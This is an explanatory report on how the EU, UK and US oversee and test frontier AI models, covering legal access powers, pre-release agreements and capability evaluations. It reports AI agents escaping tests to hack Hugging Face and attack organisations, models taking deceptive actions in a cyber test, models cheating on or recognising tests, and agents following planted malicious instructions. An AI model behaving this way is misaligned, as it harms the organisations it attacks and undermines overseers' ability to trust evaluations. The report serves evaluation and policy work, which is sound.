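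The Commission then issues a decision that demands access and sets a time limit. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand much more than a customer's connection to the model, including access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees have. The Commission can set a minimum speed, which stops a company from technically complying with a connection too slow for testing. It can also make the company switch off its logs where the evaluation must stay confidential, so that the company cannot study the test questions and prepare the model for them.

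Outside experts can run the tests on the Commission's behalf. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with the developer, or with other providers, over at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward because AI companies are the evaluators' main customers. The regulation does not ban everyone who has had such a contract, and a total ban might leave too few qualified people.

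If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce it. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to European competition cases, where firms often settle by promising to change their behaviour.

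A company that refuses access or ignores a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph put 3 per cent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it imposes a fine.

This is not a licensing system, because developers do not need the Office's approval to launch a model. If the Office works through every step, the model may well be on sale before testing starts. In an emergency, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The second condition limits this power, because a company could follow every rule and still build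 something dangerous.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The Office first used its new powers in late August 2026. It sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, external testing and the monitoring of models after release, and the other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

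The requests followed a summer in which models escaped from tests. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations after it gained access to the internet. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reported that on 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give her the full picture. She had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

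A legal duty to report cannot produce information that the company does not have, and it helps little if the company leaves something out and nobody outside notices. The Office runs an anonymous whistleblower channel that could reveal such omissions. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) says employees and contractors can use it to send reports and answer follow-up questions.

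The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It will need staff to run them. Earlier in 2026, Virkkunen said that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The policy group Pour Demain, whose study Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

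In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Office was still at this first step with the two companies that worried it most. Christoph notes that the Commission's early cases against social media platforms also produced no fines in their first year, though platforms took the rules more seriously once it started asking questions.

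The proceedings would also test how early in a model's life the Act applies. The Act contains exemptions for research, and the escapes happened during internal testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research could avoid this problem. If that argument fails, the Office may have least authority before release, when testing is most useful and when the British institute, which is on good terms with the developers, already does much of its work.

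## Getting access to a model before release

The British and American institutes have no legal power to require access to unreleased models, so they need an agreement with each developer whose models they want to test. They usually sign a memorandum of understanding, which states what both sides intend to do but is normally not legally binding.

### From memorandum to findings

MeriTalk reported in May 2026 that the US centre's agreements cover evaluations before release, further assessments afterwards, and research. They also support what the centre called "voluntary product improvements", meaning that the developer learns of faults and decides how to respond. Public accounts of the agreements mention no minimum number of testing days or guaranteed level of access, so the two sides presumably settle both for each model.

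The developer usually keeps the model's weights on its own computers and gives the institute's staff a private connection for sending the model questions and tasks and recording its responses. The developer often keeps training and adjusting the model during this testing, so the public may get a slightly different version. The institute's findings strictly apply only to the version it tested.

The developer chooses the launch date, which usually determines how long testers have. A week is enough to run automated sets of questions, but it is much less adequate for tests in which specialists attack the safeguards by hand or a model works through a long task many times. A short test that finds no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

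The institute then reports privately to the developer, ideally with the exact prompts that caused each failure so that engineers can reproduce it. The developer can fix the fault, delay the launch or release the model anyway. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Developers benefit from cooperating because they get free testing from people with access to secret knowledge, and they can mention the test when they launch the model.

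### What each level of access shows

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network. Through the *public interface*, the version customers will use, the model may refuse. The tester then learns that the safeguards stopped this request in this wording, but not whether the model has the skill.

Testers can find that out by using a *version with the safeguards removed*. If it completes the break-in in four attempts out of ten, the tester knows roughly what a criminal could do with stolen weights or a good jailbreak. But testing this version doesn't show how hard the jailbreak would be to find, so a tester who wants to judge the risk from the finished product needs both versions.

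The UK institute has at least sometimes had access to model versions that the public does not. In August 2026 it disclosed that two leading models had taken deceptive actions during a cyber test. Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that the versions the institute tested "aren't available to the general public". He did not explain how they differed from the public ones.

*Reasoning text* is the working that many recent models write out before they answer, which developers often shorten or hide from customers. A tester reading it might learn things the final score would not show, such as that one of the four successful break-ins depended on a password the testers had carelessly left accessible, or that the model had identified the exercise as a test. Reasoning text is imperfect evidence, because what a model writes does not always match the process that produced its answer, but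 it can help testers decide what to investigate. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, similarly told the Associated Press that someone who checks only that an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way.

*Internal documents* include training records, the company's own test results and its release plans. They can show whether the test questions were in the training data, what the company's staff found, and whether customers will get tools that the tester's version lacked. Without them, a tester can judge the model but not the company's argument that the model is safe. Voluntary arrangements seem least likely to provide this level of access, and it is where the EU's legal powers differ most from a memorandum.

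### The promises of 2023 and the agreements that followed

How well the companies kept their first promises to Britain depends partly on what they promised. The statement from the Bletchley summit recognised the importance of collaborating on tests, but in a May 2024 statement on WiredGov, a House of Commons committee said the summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to the institute. By then Politico had reported that the institute could not get some companies' models before release. According to Computer Weekly, the committee was concerned by those reports.

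The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. This would have needed no new law, but the institute would have been exposing companies whose goodwill it still depended on. The Labour government that took office that summer promised to go further. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was still to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, and the bill never appeared.

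Access improved while it was still voluntary. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief. The early failures were therefore a poor guide to what voluntary access could achieve once the institute had staff and a reputation.

The American institute had written agreements sooner, announcing them with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Trump administration later renegotiated both. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a Commerce Department spokesperson describing the partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda. The new terms reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions to the centre and the President's AI action plan. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google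 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The centre said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that companies honoured the agreements often enough for the centre to do real work, but the figure does not show how extensive the access was or how many tests came early enough to affect a launch. Meta was not among the five companies, although it has released open-weight models.

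### The executive order on previewing models

The next change began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability and that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, was already using. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans* reported that this led the White House to consider requiring government review of new models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, was milder. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

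The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure. National security agencies build a classified set of benchmarks for a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners". These partners include firms that run critical infrastructure, and early access gives them a chance to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the same tool.

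Publishing the benchmarks would tell attackers what the agencies consider dangerous and let developers train their models to the test. But because the benchmarks are secret, a developer presumably has to let the government run the tests before it can learn whether the order applies to its model. Because the benchmarks measure hacking ability, a model that could help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might not count as covered.

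The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly to the NSA director both writing the standard and applying it, because nobody outside can then catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since no criteria exist.

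The government began restricting releases before it had a framework. In June it placed an export control order on Anthropic, and the company pulled Mythos and Fable, as CNN's Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. About two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called this the first pre-emptive request of its kind to an American AI company. OpenAI agreed, and its executives said at a briefing that the promised voluntary framework did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

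Whether companies could refuse is in dispute. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that two unnamed sources told CNBC the administration was now dictating who got early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an administration official's reply that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Even if the official is right about the law, a company that has just watched a competitor withdraw its best models after an export order is likely to feel pressure to agree to a request from the same government.

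On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Three people familiar with a meeting between officials and companies the next day said that the government would review only closed models, according to GigaLaw's summary, *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If open-weight models are exempt, abilities that put a closed model under review could be free to download, without any review, about half a year later.

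CBS News reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It remained so on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it. One unknown was whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which by then mattered a great deal in London.

### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to a set of approved American organisations, and the UK institute was not among them. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic said in its launch post, as quoted by the Greek news site Enikos, that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

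British ministers emphasised the access they still had. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, after the Prime Minister faced a question about the model in the Commons on 9 September, the Cabinet Office said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. Parliament was struggling to question the institute directly. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, had asked for a meeting in July. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he complained that the institute had only just replied and had offered a date when MPs would be away.

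Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, wrote to Byrne that month that Anthropic had "made clear" when it released Mythos 5.1 that no organisation outside the US had access. He also said the institute spoke with the company daily and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including Astra. His letter confirms that the institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1 but does not establish why.

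Politico offered an explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

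A British official, also unnamed, then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The story is fairly strong because sources in both governments supported it, but no government or company confirmed it on the record. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. The British government said only that it continued to work closely with the United States and the companies.

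The senior American official told Politico that early review had been "our policy with every new frontier model". By this account, the White House wanted the US to go first and did not object to British testing. But if the American review takes most of the time before launch, the British testers get the model too late for the developer to act on what they find. The official's claim also leaves some doubt about whether the request led to Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presented the decision as a result of the request, and the wording of the launch post is consistent with that, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation.

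The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. In a speech the next day, Narayan said that Britain had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He said the institute was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

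The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so "retain" was a careful word. The one model Narayan named came from Google, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that the institute received the models it had reportedly gone without. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days for Anthropic's most restricted model.

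Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. By 30 November, Andy Burnham had told a committee of MPs that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. LBC also reported that he announced a new cabinet committee on AI, but mentioned no new power to demand a model.

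### Voluntary or compulsory access

The best argument for voluntary access is that it has often worked, and quickly, as it did for the UK institute with Mythos. A tester on good terms with the company may also get help that is hard to specify in law, such as a quick answer from an engineer about why a model behaved oddly. If the tester could punish the company, lawyers would probably check what the engineers sent.

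The case for compulsory access is stronger when a company has something to lose from the test, because under a voluntary system the developer most worried about what testers will find can keep them out. In November 2026 Byrne's committee reported that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. It called for a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks, pause risky training and delay a release.

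Separating the institute from the regulator is meant to let the institute provide technical evidence while the regulator threatens enforcement. This could preserve some of the trust that voluntary testing depends on. But developers would know that the evidence might reach the regulator, and the most cautious would probably treat the institute as part of the regulator anyway.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the US House of Representatives on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations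 before releasing the model. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do this job.

The bill would allow release if the government missed its deadline, which addresses the fear that a slow agency could hold up an entire industry. But an understaffed agency would let models through by default, and the public might assume that someone had examined them.

A British law would face a different problem, because the leading developers are American. The reported obstacle in September 2026 was a request from the US government, and a right to demand models under British law would have left Anthropic and OpenAI caught between the two governments. Britain could threaten to keep a model off its market, but the companies might reasonably fear the US government more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on privileged access and do more work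 that needs nobody's permission, such as building up Britain's private testing industry and researching ways to verify what AI developers and agents do.

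## Measuring dangerous capabilities

Once an institute has access to a model, it has to turn a general worry, such as whether the model would help criminals break into companies, into something it can measure. It cannot test this directly, but it can build a mock company network, tell the model to take it over and record how far the model gets. Hacking tests illustrate the procedure well because the UK institute, which calls itself AISI in its publications, has explained in some detail how it runs them.

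### From a risk to a score

Testers first decide whose abilities they want to measure. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how AI could make biology more dangerous by lowering the barriers for people with little expertise or by increasing the maximum harm that skilled people can do. Testers can watch novices work with the model to study the first risk, but they need problems that experts struggle with to study the second. In hacking, they can also measure what a model does on its own after someone gives it a target.

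They then break the risk into tasks with a clear end. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, testers hide some text, the "flag", in a vulnerable computer system, and the model passes if it finds the flag. The UK institute has 96 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could manage the easiest, while the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience. Real attacks combine many such skills, so the institute also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish.

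A score of 40 per cent on these tasks is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on them. Testers therefore set a human baseline, either by giving experts the tasks or by asking them to estimate how long the tasks would take. Timing experts is more reliable but expensive, especially for tasks that take a working day.

A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a *scaffold*, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. They also set a budget in *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The UK institute allows 2.5 million tokens per task when comparing models over several years, and 100 million per attempt on a range. At advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. Models usually score higher with a bigger budget, so a score is hard to interpret if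 the budget isn't reported.

The same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time, because it chooses its words partly at random. The institute therefore repeats each task, usually five or ten times. A program can check a flag or count the completed steps of an attack, while a human expert or another model has to grade written answers against a marking scheme. Testers also have to read some of the transcripts, because models sometimes pass by cheating. Finally, they estimate how much the score might have varied by chance.

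### Inspect, the shared testing platform

In spring 2024 the UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The institute develops Inspect with the company Meridian Labs. Inspect's documentation defines an evaluation as a *task* with three parts. The *dataset* contains the questions or challenges, usually with the correct answers. The *solver* is the procedure that gets an answer from the model, and the *scorer* grades that answer.

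In one of the documentation's examples, the dataset is a list of capture-the-flag challenges and their files. The solver prompts the model to explore a Linux computer and find the flag, and lets it run commands and Python code. The computer is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to stop the model from affecting anything outside. The model reasons, runs a command, reads the result and repeats this for up to 30 messages, with three chances to submit an answer. The scorer marks an answer correct if it contains the flag. To test a different model, the user changes the model name in the command that starts the test.

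Scoring is harder when a correct answer can be worded in more than one way. Inspect can use a model to grade such answers, but by default it uses the model being tested, so a careful tester would choose a different grader.

Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations and is used well beyond the British government. In a post about its engineering methods, AISI quotes METR as calling Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* reports that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, decided to switch after a three-month trial, although it had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework. The US centre has used Inspect to test Chinese models. Common software lets one institute rerun another's test without rebuilding it, though a fault in the software could affect everyone's results.

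### The Last Ones

The UK institute's best-known cyber range is a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four sections, and an attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, so the exercise does not test whether it could break in.

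Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

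Doubling the success rate sounds like a big improvement, but ten attempts are very few. One way to show the uncertainty is a 95 per cent *Wilson interval*, a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For *s* successes in *n* attempts, with p = s/n and z = 1.96, the formula is:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

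With 3 successes in 10, the centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval is about 11 to 60 per cent. With 6 successes, it is about 31 to 83 per cent. The intervals overlap between 31 and 60 per cent, so both versions could have the same true success rate, such as 45 per cent.

Overlap is only a rough guide to whether two results differ, but a direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six and three about 37 per cent of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better at this range.

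The institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier failure also shows that low scores can be hard to interpret. The model had got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the institute could not tell how good it was at attacking the industrial equipment.

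| Model | Result published | Full completions of The Last Ones | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

Even the counts for a single model can vary. Digital Today gave GPT-5.5's result as 2 of 10 when the institute first reported on it, but the May figures put it at 3 of 10. One attempt changes the score by ten percentage points, so gaps that small are a poor basis for ranking models. The average number of steps completed is often more useful because it distinguishes an attempt that fails at step 30 from one that fails at step 3.

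### The cyber time horizon

The UK institute also summarises a model's results on its narrow tasks as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures each task's length by the estimated time a human expert would need. The institute timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses the model's results on short and long tasks to calculate the length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

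The 16 minutes is how long a human would take, and the model may be much faster or slower. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve one problem that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would grow to 2.8 times its length at the earlier rate and almost six times at the later one. The newer estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. The AI Security Institute's Trends Report, which also gave eight months, plotted models from early 2023 onwards. Some of the revision may therefore come from leaving out the slower early years, although the institute describes it as an acceleration.

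The revised figure does not depend on any one model, since leaving out any single model gives a result between 4.1 and 5 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that the institute calculated from METR's separate tests of software engineering.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, but the institute could not measure by how much. Only six of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When a model passes nearly every task, the tests can set only a lower bound on its ability. The institute said it was unclear whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

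### Chemistry and biology

Testers assess the risk of biological weapons by measuring skills that legitimate scientists also need, because they cannot let anyone finish a weapon to see whether a model helps. The AI Security Institute keeps the details of its riskiest tasks secret but has published their general design and many of the results.

Its simplest tests are two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in 2024. By late 2025, the best model exceeded the biology experts' score by about 60 per cent, which implies a score of around 61 per cent.

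In a longer test, the model writes a *protocol*, the instructions for a laboratory procedure. Two grading models mark the protocol out of ten, and a mark below five means it lacks an essential component. The institute checked the marks by having selected protocols carried out in a real laboratory. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute also reported that models were up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping people work out why an experiment had failed. They did less well on some longer tasks, and still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish.

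These results show what information models can provide, but the argument about novices depends on what people can do with it. In one of the institute's studies, non-experts wrote protocols with either a frontier model or only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the implied success rate with a model would be about 54 per cent. That is still a large effect, but it concerns writing plans rather than carrying them out.

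Laboratory work also takes practical skill, and the evidence on whether AI models help novices with it conflicts. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's statement that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM" (large language model). Wet lab tasks involve handling chemicals and living material. The statement comes from internal studies and gives no figure for how many comparable novices would have succeeded without a model, so it is hard to tell how much the model helped.

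The largest public randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), dealt with that problem by comparing novices who had models with novices who had only the internet. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were science and technology undergraduates, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the organisation behind the trial. They worked independently on five basic tasks over eight weeks. The researchers registered their statistical plan before they knew which results belonged to which group, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

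The trial found no significant difference between the groups in how often people completed the whole set of tasks. This is good evidence against a dramatic effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, because 153 people are too few to detect small differences reliably. Models have also improved considerably since then. Someone relying only on the question-and-answer scores would probably have expected a bigger effect.

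There is less public evidence about skilled users. In October 2026, AISI published tests of whether AI coding agents could re-create specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to such a tool is less effective, because a skilled user could have an agent rebuild it.

### The US centre's tests of Chinese models

The US centre, then called CAISI, published its first big evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, under instructions in President Trump's AI Action Plan. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The centre also found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for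 similar performance.

In security tests set in a simulated office, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. Some agents sent fraudulent emails or gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

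Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that the report called Chinese models "adversary AI". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an essay on his website, Eric Hartford objected that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. He also used the essay's title to accuse NIST of turning open science into a "security scare".

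Hartford has a point about the framing, because a model that is easy to trick puts its users at risk even if its maker never intended to harm them. But his objection does not undermine the measurements, and a company choosing a model for its email system would want to know about the 12-fold difference whatever the cause.

The choice of comparison also matters, because most of the American models were closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a closer match for DeepSeek's models because it also has open weights. CAISI published scores for both in December 2025, with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 54.8 per cent of the problems in a standard software engineering test, compared with 42.6 per cent for gpt-oss, but did worse than gpt-oss on both hacking tests. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss in software engineering and on one of the hacking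 tests, but scored below GPT-5 on all three tests.

By May 2026 the centre had a more careful way to say how far behind a model was. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI adapted a method from school examinations called *item response theory*. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each problem as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the problem is:

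p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a problem's difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and the centre converts the abilities to a points scale. Every extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given problem were more than 12 times as high. On problems that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

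The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of problems. On one mathematics competition both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent, which is too high to separate them. On PortBench, a secret test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

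The centre committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But outsiders cannot check the secret PortBench questions. In 2025 the centre had reported that DeepSeek was more expensive than a comparable American model. This time it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, which suggests that it was not simply looking for bad news about DeepSeek.

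The centre published its fullest report that July, on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The centre ran the model on its own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also used Z.ai's recommended wording for the mathematics questions. Scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without that wording, so a tester could make a rival's model look weaker by leaving it out.

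### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The UK's AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail closed models by 4 to 7 months on hacking. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, released between January and September 2025.

The institute used 70 of its narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and The Last Ones. Together with the US results, this gives several estimates of the gap for the same two models:

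| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK, The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
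| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US, overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The two institutes used different problems but agree closely on GLM-5.2's hacking ability. The gap is larger on the cyber range, which requires a model to follow a plan for a long time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's result there is outside the headline figure of 4 to 7 months, though the institute treats range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

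Models can differ more in price than in ability. One attempt at the range cost $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which partly makes up for its lower success rate on tasks where failure has no penalty.

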